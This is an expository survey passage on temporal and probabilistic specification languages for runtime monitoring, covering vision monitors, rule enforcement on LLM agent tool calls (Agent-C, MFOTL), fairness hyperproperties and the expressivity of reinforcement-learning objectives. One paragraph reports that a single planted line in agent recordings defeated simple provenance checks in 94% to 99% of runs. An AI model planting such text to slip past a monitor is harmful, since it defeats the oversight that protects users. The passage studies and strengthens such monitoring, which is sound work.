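Rewriting a rule can save more time than using faster hardware. At 200 frames, one version of "no object moves" takes about 360 times as long to check as the other. The slower version compares each object with itself in every later frame. The faster version requires the intersection of each object's regions over time to equal their union, which needs neither a stored time nor a second variable.

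For the occlusion rule, the researchers also varied the number of objects in 25 frames. In theory, doubling the number of objects multiplies the time by up to 8. Measured times rose from 0.06 seconds with 5 objects to 0.44 with 10, 2.4 with 20 and 20 with 40. These speeds are fine for searching recordings overnight, but 200 frames are only 8 seconds of video at 25 frames per second, so this monitor could not run in real time in a moving car.

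### Reference images as predicates

STPL needs a detector, a classifier and a tracker before it can evaluate a formula. Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), developed by Kapoor and colleagues, needs none of these. It compares an encoding of the current image with encodings of reference images. If a predicate has several reference images, it also needs a rule for combining the distances between encodings, such as taking the smallest.

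Formulas combine these predicates using only "not", "and" and "until". ETL has no quantifiers or "next" operator, so it is as expressive as LTL without "next", over propositions of the form "the scene looks like one of these images". It can express "grasp an object, then place it", but not that the object placed is the one that was grasped.

The paper gives two methods for setting the distance threshold. One picks the threshold with the best F1 score, an average of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The other gives a guarantee:

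1. Collect calibration runs with correct labels, and choose an error level α, such as 0.1.
2. In each run, take the frames where the proposition is really true, and record the largest distance among them. This is the hardest frame to recognise.
3. Sort these distances. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 37th smallest, because 0.9 × 41 rounds up to 37.

With probability at least 90%, the threshold then catches every frame where the proposition is true in a new run from the same source. The proof assumes that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new camera position or a new kind of object can break this assumption.

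The guarantee's usefulness depends on where the predicate appears in the formula, because the threshold limits missed detections but nothing limits false ones. It is therefore more useful for "never enter the obstacle zone", where the dangerous error is missing an entry, than for "reach the goal", where the dangerous error is reporting that the robot reached the goal when it did not. Guarantees for several predicates also weaken when combined. If two guarantees each hold with probability 90%, the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 80%.

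In a simulated driving task with 100 runs, the guaranteed threshold raised recall for reaching a goal from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the obstacle zone, it lowered recall from 0.94 to 0.92, so it is not always the more cautious choice in practice. The monitor recognised "first A, then B" correctly in every test run.

On three simulated robot-arm tasks, ETL with the best-F1 threshold reached an average F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. With the guaranteed threshold, ETL scored 0.789, about the same as that monitor. On five real recordings of robot arms, ETL scored 0.813 and Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from 2024, scored 0.390. This result is weak evidence about how ETL compares with larger or newer models. ETL found the right order of phases in four of the five recordings and failed in one where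 the encoder's embeddings of the phases were too similar.

### Certified margins from images

A guarantee for whole formulas needs a different design. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) keep hand-written predicates over physical quantities, such as "the clearance in front is large enough", and train a network to estimate their values from images. The formulas belong to a past-time version of STL, so the monitor does not need to predict the future. It outputs a lower bound on the formula's satisfaction margin. If the bound is positive, the monitor certifies that the rule is satisfied; otherwise it reports "uncertain".

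So that the operator can change the rule after training, the paper fixes a list of building blocks. Each block is true if one predicate held throughout a recent interval, or if it held at some point in that interval. A rule can be any combination of blocks joined by "and" and "or". With 7 predicates, 5 intervals and 2 temporal operators ("throughout" and "at some point"), there are 70 blocks. The network estimates the margin of each block, and the list of these margins is called the "semantic basis".

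The margin of any permitted rule can be computed from the 70 values, because joining two conditions with "and" gives the smaller of their margins and joining them with "or" gives the larger. No smaller basis would work with the decoders the paper allows, since each block is itself a permitted rule. Storing all 7 predicates for the current step and the previous 16 would take 119 values.

The same structure extends the guarantee from the blocks to the rules. If two numbers each have a lower bound, the smaller bound is a lower bound on the smaller number, and the larger bound is a lower bound on the larger number. So if calibration provides bounds that hold for all blocks together with probability 90%, the resulting bounds hold for every permitted rule with the same probability. The errors do not add up as they do for separate ETL predicates. Hoxha and colleagues say ETL has no certified coverage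 bounds, which is accurate for whole formulas, but ETL does have the recall guarantee for single predicates.

The researchers compared this monitor with a "rolling" one, which estimates only the 7 current values and stores them as time passes. Each monitor subtracts a safety radius from its estimate. For the rule that the front clearance was sufficient throughout the last K steps, the radii in a simulated pedestrian crossing were:

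| K | Semantic basis | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2.25 |

If both monitors estimate a margin of 1.5 for K = 16, the semantic basis certifies the rule with a bound of 0.94, while the rolling monitor gets a bound of −0.75 and reports "uncertain". The rolling monitor must allow for the worst error at any of 17 steps, whereas the semantic basis estimates the minimum over those steps directly. On real driving data from Waymo, the semantic basis had the smaller radius at all three horizons.

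The guarantee behind these figures holds only at one randomly chosen moment in each run. With a guarantee for all moments at once, the semantic monitor certified far fewer steps. For K = 16 at the crossing, where the rule was practically always true, the share fell from 87.4% to 36.5%. The reported radii also come from calibrating for one rule at a time, which reuses the stored errors and needs no new data. A single calibration for all rules would give radii at least as large.

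The monitor certifies rules less often when they are hard to satisfy. A combination of three safety predicates on the Waymo data was true 34% of the time, but the semantic monitor certified it only 2.6% of the time. The language also lacks quantifiers, and a predicate like "clearance to the nearest pedestrian" may refer to a different pedestrian at each step.

### Rules for tool calls

The need for data is clearer with language-model agents, because their actions are tool calls with arguments, but much of the work on them still uses propositional logic. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) checks recorded agent runs against LTL formulas, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives G(¬auth → ¬access) as a typical rule. An agent obeys that rule even if a customer logs in as herself and then reads somebody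 else's order.

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, has a language for such cases. It has five basic patterns, in which f and g are tools, x and y their arguments, and c and d conditions. They correspond to the following formulas of first-order temporal logic:

| Agent-C | First-order temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Before(f(x), c, g(y), d) | G ∀x (f(x) ∧ c → O ∃y (g(y) ∧ d)) |
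| After(f(x), c, g(y), d) | G ∀x (f(x) ∧ c → X F ∃y (g(y) ∧ d)) |
| Seq(f(x), c, g(y), d) | F ∃x (f(x) ∧ c ∧ X F ∃y (g(y) ∧ d)) |
| Forall(f(x), c) | G ∀x (f(x) → c) |
| Exists(f(x), c) | F ∃x (f(x) ∧ c) |

The condition d may mention both x and y, so it can link two calls. In the paper's rule for a shop's customer service agent, before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. Expressing this in LTL would require a separate formula for every order and user.

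Conditions can also query the tools' current data through functions that the tool developers write. For example, the rule that a refund must go to the original payment method or a gift card uses a function that checks the payment method in the shop's records. The calls may not contain this information, so no temporal logic over the calls alone could state the rule.

The patterns relate at most two calls, and none can forbid a third call between them, as "until" can. A rule requiring that the user has not logged out since the lookup would therefore have to get that fact from the tools' data. The patterns also can't set deadlines. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists Agent-C among the tools that target LTL, but Kamath and colleagues translate its rules into first-order logic, and the links between arguments depend on that translation.

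Before a tool runs, Agent-C uses a solver to test whether the sequence so far, extended by the proposed call, is compatible with the rules. If it is not, the model has to generate another call. Agent-C can block a forbidden call this way, but it cannot force the agent to make a required one, so if the agent ends a session with an After rule still unfulfilled, Agent-C only marks the ending as an error.

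The evaluation used retail and airline tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. The table shows the share of behaviour that conformed to the policies and the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking them:

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

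A system that blocks every violating call should reach 100% compliance if its rules match the policies, so the completion rates are more informative. By that measure, the restrictions did not make the agents less useful. The effect on completion was larger for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, which completed 25.5% of the retail tasks without restrictions and 53.3% with Agent-C.

MFOTL is the more general alternative. It has unrestricted quantifiers, nested temporal operators, "since" and time bounds, so it can state both the logout rule and a rule such as

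G ∀a (transfer(a) → O[0,10] approve(a)),

which requires approval of each transfer within the 10 minutes before it. One further extension concerns numbers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that a limit on the rate of false alarms in a rolling window is awkward in a purely Boolean logic. For a fixed number of steps one can encode the possible cases, but a first-order logic that can count and sum states the limit directly.

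*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used the existing monitor MonPoly to test MFOTL on recorded runs from three agent benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. The recordings limited the results more than the logic did. They never contain timestamps, so a monitor cannot evaluate the 10-minute bound, and they rarely contain approvals. Without recorded approvals, the formula above is false whenever the agent transfers money, so the rule becomes "never transfer money".

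Rules about where a value came from worked better, because some recordings do contain that information. Such a rule might allow a transfer only to an account the user has named. But an attacker can often write into the same recording. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged.

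## How are fairness and robustness written, when no single run shows a violation?

Suppose a bank uses a trained classifier to decide on loan applications. Each run is one application, with the applicant's features at step 0 and the decision at step 1. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) gives the rule that a person with no income should be denied a loan. LTL can state this rule, because a single approval can violate it. Two common fairness requirements are harder:

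- Similar applicants get the same decision. One application never violates this by itself, because there is nothing to compare it with.
- Both groups of applicants, A and B, have the same probability of approval. A single approval or rejection is compatible with every probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Recording the bank's whole log as one long trace helps to compare similar applicants, since both may then appear in the same trace. But the log does not determine the bank's approval probabilities. If it shows ten approvals for group A and ten rejections for group B, a bank that approves half of each group could still have produced it, with a probability of about one in a million. Some languages for such requirements therefore extend LTL to compare several runs, and others extend it to measure probabilities.

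### Comparing runs with HyperLTL

A system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its traces does. A hyperproperty is a property of the system's whole set of traces, so formally it is a set of sets of traces. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to express such properties. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces, "for all traces π" (∀π) or "there is a trace π" (∃π), followed by an LTL formula in which each proposition is labelled with the trace it refers to. The temporal operators move all the traces forward together.

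The original examples come from computer security. One of them, observational determinism, requires that users without access to secrets see the same outputs whenever they enter the same inputs. The rule about similar applicants has the same form:

∀π ∀π′ (similar(π, π′) → X(approve_π ↔ approve_π′)).

Here "similar" stands for a Boolean combination of propositions from step 0 of both traces. If the bank records income in bands, two traces might count as similar when they have the same debts and the same or neighbouring income bands, whatever the group. HyperLTL has no arithmetic, so it cannot compare two raw incomes without an encoding like this.

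Robustness of a classifier means that a small change to the input does not change the class. (The satisfaction margin of STL, often also called "robustness", is a different concept.) *Fairify* (2022) defines it for a model M and a fixed input x₀ as

∀x′ (‖x₀ − x′‖ ≤ δ → M(x₀) = M(x′)).

To write this in HyperLTL, let "ref" be true if the input is x₀, and "near" if the input is within δ of x₀. For a classifier with two classes, the formula is

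∀π ∀π′ (ref_π ∧ near_π′ → X(approve_π ↔ approve_π′)).

Robustness around a fixed input x₀ can correctly be treated as a property of single runs, as in *CertiFair* (2022), or of pairs of runs. If engineers already know that the classifier approves x₀, the one-run formula near → X approve is enough. They need the two-run formula if the specification leaves the class of x₀ open, for example because it has to apply to every retrained version of the classifier.

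Global robustness drops the fixed input and compares all pairs of nearby inputs, which is too strict without exceptions. If a classifier approves one applicant and rejects another, and small changes to the features lead from one to the other, the decision has to change somewhere along the way. The two applicants on either side of that point violate the rule, so only a classifier that gives everyone the same decision would satisfy it. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) therefore takes the network's confidence into account, so that inputs near the decision boundary do not count as violations. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes another solution, which gives the network an additional output for "not robust here".

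### Why LTL cannot compare runs

Suppose an LTL formula φ defined the rule about similar applicants, and that Ann and Bob are similar. A system whose only run is "Ann, approved" obeys the rule, so that trace satisfies φ. The same is true of a system whose only run is "Bob, rejected". A system with both runs must then satisfy φ, because LTL checks each trace separately, yet this system violates the rule.

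The argument does not depend on the temporal operators, so it also applies to PSL and the timed logics. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) notes the same limit for QPTL, which can define every omega-regular property of single traces. HyperLTL contains LTL as the special case with one quantifier.

Engineers can still use tools for single runs if they change the system instead of the specification language. *CertiFair* places two copies of a network side by side to form a product network. One run of the product contains both inputs and both outputs, so a comparison between two runs of the original network becomes a property of one run of the product.

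### What a monitor can refute

A monitor for a hyperproperty receives more and more runs, so a permanent verdict must hold however the known runs continue and whatever new runs arrive. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, work out which HyperLTL formulas allow such verdicts:

- If all quantifiers are "for all", a monitor can never confirm the formula, except in the trivial case where no traces could violate it, because later runs may always break it. It can refute the formula once it has found a violating combination of runs. For similar applicants, two runs are enough.
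- If all quantifiers are "there exists", the situation is reversed. One suitable combination of runs confirms the formula, and nothing refutes it.
- If "there exists" follows "for all", hardly any formula is monitorable when runs can keep arriving. Take the rule that every rejected applicant from group B has a counterpart in group A who has the same features and was also rejected. A missing counterpart may still turn up, and the next applicant may have features that the monitor has never seen. With a fixed number of runs, the monitor can decide at the end.

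A hyperproperty is hypersafety if every violation shows up in finitely many finite prefixes. Hypersafety is the counterpart of safety for single traces, and the rule about similar applicants is an example.

A monitor may need a lot of memory to refute a rule, even if the rule can be refuted in principle. If all runs had to end in the same decision, the monitor could store one run and compare all later ones with it. If only similar applicants must get the same decision, it has to store the decision for each kind of applicant. With 10,000 different applicants stored, a new one requires 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 if the monitor checks each pair in both orders, which is unnecessary because similarity is symmetric.

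The monitor may also wait a long time before two similar people apply. Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a parallel setting in which a fixed number of runs proceed at the same time, as in security systems that execute a program repeatedly with different secret inputs. A bank could do the same by resubmitting each application with only the group changed. The monitor could then compare the two runs and discard them, but it would detect only unfairness that this change reveals.

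### Putting a threshold on a probability

HyperLTL cannot express equal approval rates. Suppose one bank approves half of each group, and another approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Both banks can approve or reject an applicant from either group, so their sets of traces are identical and no hyperproperty distinguishes them. Clarkson and colleagues left probabilistic policies to future work.

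Probabilistic LTL adds a probability threshold θ to an LTL formula φ. The resulting formula, P≥θ(φ), holds for a system if a random run satisfies φ with probability at least θ. For example, P≥0.99(G ¬hole) allows the delivery robot to fall into a hole in at most 1% of runs. Statistical verification tests such formulas by sampling runs, and researchers have also learned them from trained policies.

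With one application per run, P≥0.3(A ∧ X approve) requires that at least 30% of all applicants are in group A and get a loan. If half of all applicants are in group A, the group's approval rate must be at least 60%. If only 35% are, it must be at least 86%. Equal approval rates require

P(A and approved) / P(A) = P(B and approved) / P(B).

Each threshold formula compares a sum of outcome probabilities with a constant, so any finite combination of these formulas describes a region with flat boundaries. If the group sizes are unknown, this equation describes a curved surface, so no such combination can define it.

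If a run is an endless log of independent decisions, LTL can help compare the approval rates of groups A and B. Suppose a test pairs the first applicant from A with the first from B, and starts again with the next applicant in the log whenever both get the same decision. If the approval rates are equal and neither 0 nor 1, the first pair with different decisions favours A with probability exactly one half. LTL can describe this event because the automaton that accepts it contains no counter. But few readers would recognise the formula as a fairness rule, and its probability depends on the ratio of the odds of approval rather than on the difference between the rates.

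### Arithmetic with probabilities

Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, designed a language in which such comparisons are short. They call its formulas bounded specification expressions. These are built from atomic functions, which assign a bounded number to every sequence of n observations, for some fixed n. One example takes two observations and returns 0 if both are requests and 1 otherwise. Another takes ten and returns the waiting time between a request and its grant, capped at 8.

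The value of an atomic function is its long-run average. An expression combines atomic functions and constants by addition, multiplication and division. A yes-or-no version compares the result with a threshold.

Let the log contain A or B for each applicant's group, followed by Y for a loan or N for a rejection. P(AY) is the probability that two neighbouring observations are A and Y, and P(Y | A) is P(AY)/P(A). Demographic parity, the difference between the approval rates, is then

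P(Y | A) − P(Y | B).

Replacing the minus sign with division gives another common measure, called disparate impact, which should be close to 1.

The monitor estimates each atomic function by its average so far. In the log A, N, A, Y, B, N, one of the five adjacent pairs is AY, and two of the six observations are A. The estimate of P(Y | A) is therefore (1/5)/(2/6) = 0.6, although half of the A applicants got a loan. The estimate differs because the log has one fewer pair than observations, and the difference vanishes as the log grows. The monitor needs to store only the current averages and the last n observations.

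It also puts a confidence interval around each average and combines these intervals by the same arithmetic as the expression. The intervals are valid under four assumptions:

- A Markov chain produces the observations. The next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities that never change. The monitor may be unable to see some of the state, such as an applicant's credit score.
- The chain keeps returning to every state and does not move in a fixed cycle.
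- The process has already settled into its long-run distribution when monitoring begins.
- The monitor knows an upper bound on the mixing time, which measures how quickly the chain forgets where it started.

The last assumption can make the method impractical. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the researchers used a cautious bound of about 170,590 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimate had almost settled, but the confidence interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They project that narrowing it to ±0.1 would take about 10¹² observations. For P(AY) − P(BY), which needs no division, they project about 4 × 10⁹.

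### A worked case

The numbers improve greatly if the monitor can see the whole state. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller language for this case, probabilistic specification expressions, built from the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The monitor no longer needs the mixing time or a settled start, but the chain must still have fixed probabilities and keep returning to every state.

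The monitor matches the first A applicant with the first B applicant, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair scores 1 if only the A applicant gets a loan, −1 if only the B applicant does, and 0 otherwise. These scores are independent, and their expected value is the difference between the approval rates. Scores range over an interval of width 2, so after t pairs the 95% interval extends

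√((2²/2t) · ln(2/0.05))

on either side of the average.

Suppose the bank has approved 1,240 of 2,000 applicants from A and 1,080 of 2,000 from B. The rates are 62% and 54%, so the estimated difference is 0.08. For t = 2,000, the formula gives a margin of 0.061, so the interval runs from 0.019 to 0.141. It excludes 0, which is evidence of unequal rates. With the same rates but only 500 pairs, the interval would run from −0.041 to 0.201, so equal rates would remain plausible.

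This interval contains the true value with 95% probability at any single moment chosen in advance, which Henzinger and colleagues call pointwise soundness. That guarantee is too weak for a monitor that runs continuously. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out that a monitor with only this guarantee will almost surely be wrong at least once on an infinite run. If it raises an alarm as soon as the interval excludes 0, even a perfectly fair bank can expect a false alarm eventually.

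Uniform soundness requires a 95% probability that all intervals, at all times, are correct. The formula in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* then gives an interval for 2,000 pairs that extends 0.135 on either side of the estimate and includes 0 again. The bank's monitor would need about 6,000 pairs to establish a difference of 0.08.

Both guarantees fail if the approval probabilities change, for instance because the bank retrains its classifier. Cano and colleagues show that no monitor can estimate long-run values without assumptions about the process. For example, a coin may land on tails until some unknown step and on heads forever after. After observing only tails, a monitor cannot determine whether the long-run share of heads will be 0 or 1. Calculating the share of heads so far requires no assumptions.

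The 2025 paper also changes the value of an expression from an average over all the runs the process could produce, as in the 2023 paper, to a limit along the actual run. Suppose a process picks one of two coins at random, one with a 90% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance, and tosses that coin forever. Heads and tails are equally likely on average, but in every actual run one is far more common. The 2023 assumptions exclude this process. Under the 2025 definition, the difference between heads and tails is 0.8 or −0.8, depending on the coin.

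### Fairness as a data stream

RTLola is a monitoring language that describes calculations on streams of data. Input streams carry values from the system, output streams compute new values from them, and triggers raise an alarm when a condition becomes true. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, extended it with operators for conditional probabilities and built a tool that plots the results. If a stands for approval and g for membership of group A, an alarm for demographic parity takes one line:

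trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) − a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε

These operators calculate observed frequencies without confidence intervals. If the first A applicant gets a loan and the first B applicant does not, the difference is 1 and the monitor raises an alarm. To prevent this, a user can specify a prior, which acts like a set of imaginary earlier cases. With a prior of 0.5 and a weight of 100 cases, the same two decisions give a difference of about 0.01. The prior avoids early alarms but provides no guarantee about how often the monitor will be wrong.

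The researchers first tested the tool on data from COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their rule compared the share of reoffenders in each group whom COMPAS had rated as high-risk. The monitor flagged times when the gap exceeded 0.1. The new operators shortened the specification from 30 lines to 13.

They also monitored Google Play's moderation decisions for December 2025, using a public EU database where large platforms must report such decisions. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few human moderators. The weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation, but the comparison does not adjust for the type of content, so it cannot show that moderation was unfair.

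A bounded specification expression for the long-run share would average the weekends in with the other days, and its confidence interval would rely on the probabilities never changing. RTLola can calculate the rate separately for each day and each language in the data. It can also restrict a calculation to a period of real time, such as the last 60 seconds.

### What the languages can and cannot express

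Bounded specification expressions can define properties that LTL and PSL cannot, such as "in the long run, p holds at half of all steps", since a finite automaton cannot compare two counts that grow without limit. LTL and PSL can also define properties that these expressions cannot, if the expressions describe a single infinite run, as in the 2025 version. For example, no expression can define G ¬hole, because a robot that falls into a hole once changes at most n of the sequences that an atomic function reads, which leaves the function's long-run average the same as if the robot had never fallen.

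These expressions differ from HyperLTL in the same way. One pair of similar applicants with different decisions violates the HyperLTL rule, but in an endless log it does not change the value of any expression. The expressions can, however, distinguish the two banks with identical sets of traces, which HyperLTL cannot. A formula of probabilistic LTL can limit the probability of ever falling into a hole, but it evaluates φ on one run at a time and cannot refer to two runs together, as HyperLTL can.

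Henzinger and colleagues state that bounded specification expressions are strictly more expressive than probabilistic ones, which describe only moves between states. *FairMon* compares the length of specifications but proves nothing about RTLola's expressive power. Its examples show that daily rates and separate calculations for each group are easy to write in RTLola, but not that the other languages cannot define them.

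## How do languages for stating an agent's goal compare?

In reinforcement learning, a specification can also serve as the training objective. The algorithm tries policies and moves towards those that score higher, so the objective has to determine which of two imperfect policies is better. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define a formalism's expressive power by the rankings of policies it can express.

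In the paper's setting, an environment has finitely many states and actions, with fixed probabilities for where a run starts and where each action leads. A policy gives each action a probability in each state. An objective ranks all policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. Formalism A is at least as expressive as formalism B if, in every finite environment, A can produce every ranking of policies that B can. The paper compares whole rankings rather than just best policies because training often stops short of the best policy, so the objective must also rank the other policies correctly.

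Under this definition, a formalism may use a different objective for each environment, which can hide differences between languages. Suppose the robot's only choice is the probability α with which it checks its battery at each step. If α is below 1, the robot will eventually skip a check at an even step, so even(p) has probability 1 when α = 1 and 0 otherwise. The formula G p has the same probabilities, so LTL can produce the same ranking in this environment, although it cannot define even(p).

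### Five ways to score a policy

The usual objective is a Markov reward, which assigns a number to every transition (a state, an action and the next state). A policy's value is its expected sum of discounted rewards, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1.

A reward machine adds the memory of a finite automaton. One function determines the machine's next state from what happens at each step, and another assigns a reward to each transition between states. The three-state monitor from the beginning becomes a reward machine for the delivery rule if it gives a reward of 1 whenever it moves from "delivery owed" to "no delivery owed". A Markov reward could do the same only if the environment's state recorded whether a delivery was owed.

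Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms. These five are the most relevant in practice:

| Formalism | Value of a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | expected discounted sum of the machine's rewards | policies that never fall first, all others tied |
| LTL | probability that a run satisfies the formula | three fixed routines in strict order |
| Limit-average reward | long-run average of a Markov reward | one route above another that ends in the same loop |
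| Regularised objective | discounted Markov reward minus a penalty that depends on the action probabilities | alternating two actions above repeating one |
| Nonlinear function of a Markov reward | a function applied to the expected discounted sum | policies that use all three actions above those that omit one |

For any two of the five, each can produce a ranking that the other cannot.

The fourth row is an example where memory helps. An environment switches between two states at every step, starts in either with equal probability, and offers actions a and b in both. The ranking puts the two policies that alternate between a and b above the two that repeat one action. Changing a policy's action in the second state from a to b must therefore raise its value if it takes a in the first state, and lower its value if it takes b there. A Markov reward cannot do both, because the action in the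 second state contributes the same amount whichever action the policy takes in the first. The regularisation penalty does not help, because it is also calculated separately for each state. A reward machine can store the last action and give a reward of 1 each time the action changes.

For the last row, suppose actions a, b and c earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A policy that chooses a and c equally often earns an average of 1 per step, and so does a policy that chooses all three equally often. Any function of average reward therefore gives both policies the same value, but only the second satisfies the LTL formula F a ∧ F b ∧ F c, which requires each action to be taken at least once.

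### LTL against reward machines, in both directions

In the first example, a robot stands next to a hole. At each step, it enters the hole with probability α and otherwise stays put. Once in, it cannot get out. The table compares G ¬hole with a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays out, discounted at γ = 0.99.

| α | Probability of G ¬hole | Average steps until the fall | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
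| 0 | 1 | never falls | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 10,000 | 99.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LTL puts α = 0 first and ties all the other policies, because a robot that risks a fall at every step eventually falls. No reward machine can produce this ranking:

1. A finite machine has a largest reward, so discounting makes everything after some step T almost irrelevant.
2. If α is small enough, the robot almost certainly survives until T, so its value is close to the value for α = 0.
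3. If all policies with α above 0 had the same value, the policy with α = 0 would therefore have that value too, and it could not come first.

The extra power makes training harder. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.0001 greatly improves the robot's behaviour in practice but leaves the LTL score at 0, so a learning algorithm gets no sign of progress. A fixed episode length removes this problem. Over 1,000 steps, the robot with α = 0.0001 avoids the hole with a probability of about 90%.

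Reward machines can express some rankings of policies that an LTL formula cannot. One example is ranking "always A" above "always B" above "always C" in an environment with one state and three actions. Each policy produces a single trace, on which an LTL formula is either true or false. The formula would have to be false on B's trace to rank A above B, but true on the same trace to rank B above C. A reward machine with one state can give rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, so the policies have values of 100, 0 and −100 when γ = 0.99.

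This machine uses no memory, so the example shows only that numbers allow finer grades than truth values. In a random environment, an LTL objective has grades too, since the formula can hold with any probability. Subramani and colleagues leave out STL because it is equivalent to LTL in discrete time. This equivalence holds for STL's truth values, but an objective based on STL's satisfaction margin could rank the three policies.

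### The shape of the diagram

The 17 formalisms form six levels:

| Level | What the objective may use | Number of formalisms |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | any ranking of policies | 1 |
| 5 | any number for each policy, or any ranking of the probability distributions over runs | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | any number for each distribution over runs | 3 |
| 3 | any number for each run, averaged over runs | 3 |
| 2 | the five formalisms above | 5 |
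| 1 | Markov rewards | 1 |

Level 4 covers every formalism on the levels below it, but level 3 covers only Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit averages. On level 2, three of the five formalisms cover Markov rewards, but LTL and limit averages do not. Level 5 has two kinds of objective, and neither covers the other.

Level 3 excludes objectives that depend nonlinearly on how often each run occurs. For example, a policy might be required to choose A at least half the time, with no benefit from choosing it more often. A nonlinear function can express this with a threshold, similar to those in probabilistic LTL. An average over runs cannot, because if A scores higher than B, choosing A more often always raises the average.

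It is debatable whether anyone needs such objectives. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality, they can be expressed as an average over runs, at least when only finitely many runs are possible. The threshold violates one of these axioms, independence, which implies that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer A to an even mixture of the two. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this raises doubts about the value of going beyond level 3.

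Some of the expressive power on the higher levels is also theoretical. One level 4 formalism combines several Markov rewards, but to reach that level it needs a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 40,000 functions for an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. One level 3 formalism applies a function to the discounted sum of rewards in each run, which works only if the sum identifies the run. For the same environment, the paper's construction needs a discount factor below 1/40,000.

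Allowing random rewards does not make reward machines more expressive. A stochastic reward machine outputs probability distributions over rewards, for example because the market price of ore varies. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that two machines with equal expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy. The ranking of all other policies is also the same, because a policy's value depends only on expected rewards. An ordinary reward machine that outputs the average rewards therefore expresses the same goal.

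### What the restriction to stationary policies leaves out

The comparison covers only stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues chose them because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. The negative results also hold when policies that depend on history are included, because a formalism that cannot express a particular ranking of the stationary policies cannot express any larger ranking that contains it. LTL and reward machines therefore remain incomparable.

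Some positive results fail, however. One formalism on level 5 ranks policies by how often they make each transition, with later transitions discounted. For stationary policies, these frequencies determine the whole distribution over runs, but for policies with memory they may not. For example, a policy that tosses a coin at every step to choose between a and b has the same frequencies as one that tosses it once and repeats the result forever, because both choose each action with probability ½ at every step. But a reward machine that rewards changing actions gives the first policy an average of ½ per step after the first step, and the second policy nothing.

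This matters because training with reward machines usually gives the policy access to the machine's state, as in the experiments by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues. Such a policy depends on the environment's history, so the comparison does not cover it. Counting the machine's state as part of the environment makes the policy stationary again, but then a Markov reward is enough. As with the extra proposition q, this moves the memory without removing the need for it.

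### Are reward machines weaker than LTL?

Other authors seem to disagree with this comparison, and with each other. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), reward machines subsume both LTL over finite traces and regular expressions. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls them equivalent to regular expressions and weaker than LTL. The claims use different definitions:

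| Claim | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Reward machines subsume LTL over finite traces | sets of finite traces |
| Reward machines are weaker than LTL | sets of infinite traces |
| The two are incomparable | rankings of policies by discounted reward or by probability |

The first claim is correct. For any regular language, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 exactly when the trace so far belongs to that language, whereas LTLf can define only the star-free regular languages.

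The second claim is partly right, because no finite prefix determines whether G F recharge holds, so a reward machine can never give a final reward for fulfilling it. But Shao's description of reward machines as "strictly weaker" is too strong. For example, a rule might require the robot to eventually report "done", having pressed the lamp switch an even number of times before its first report. A small reward machine can give a reward for this at the first report, but LTL cannot define the rule because it requires counting modulo two. Reward machines and LTL are therefore incomparable over infinite traces as well.

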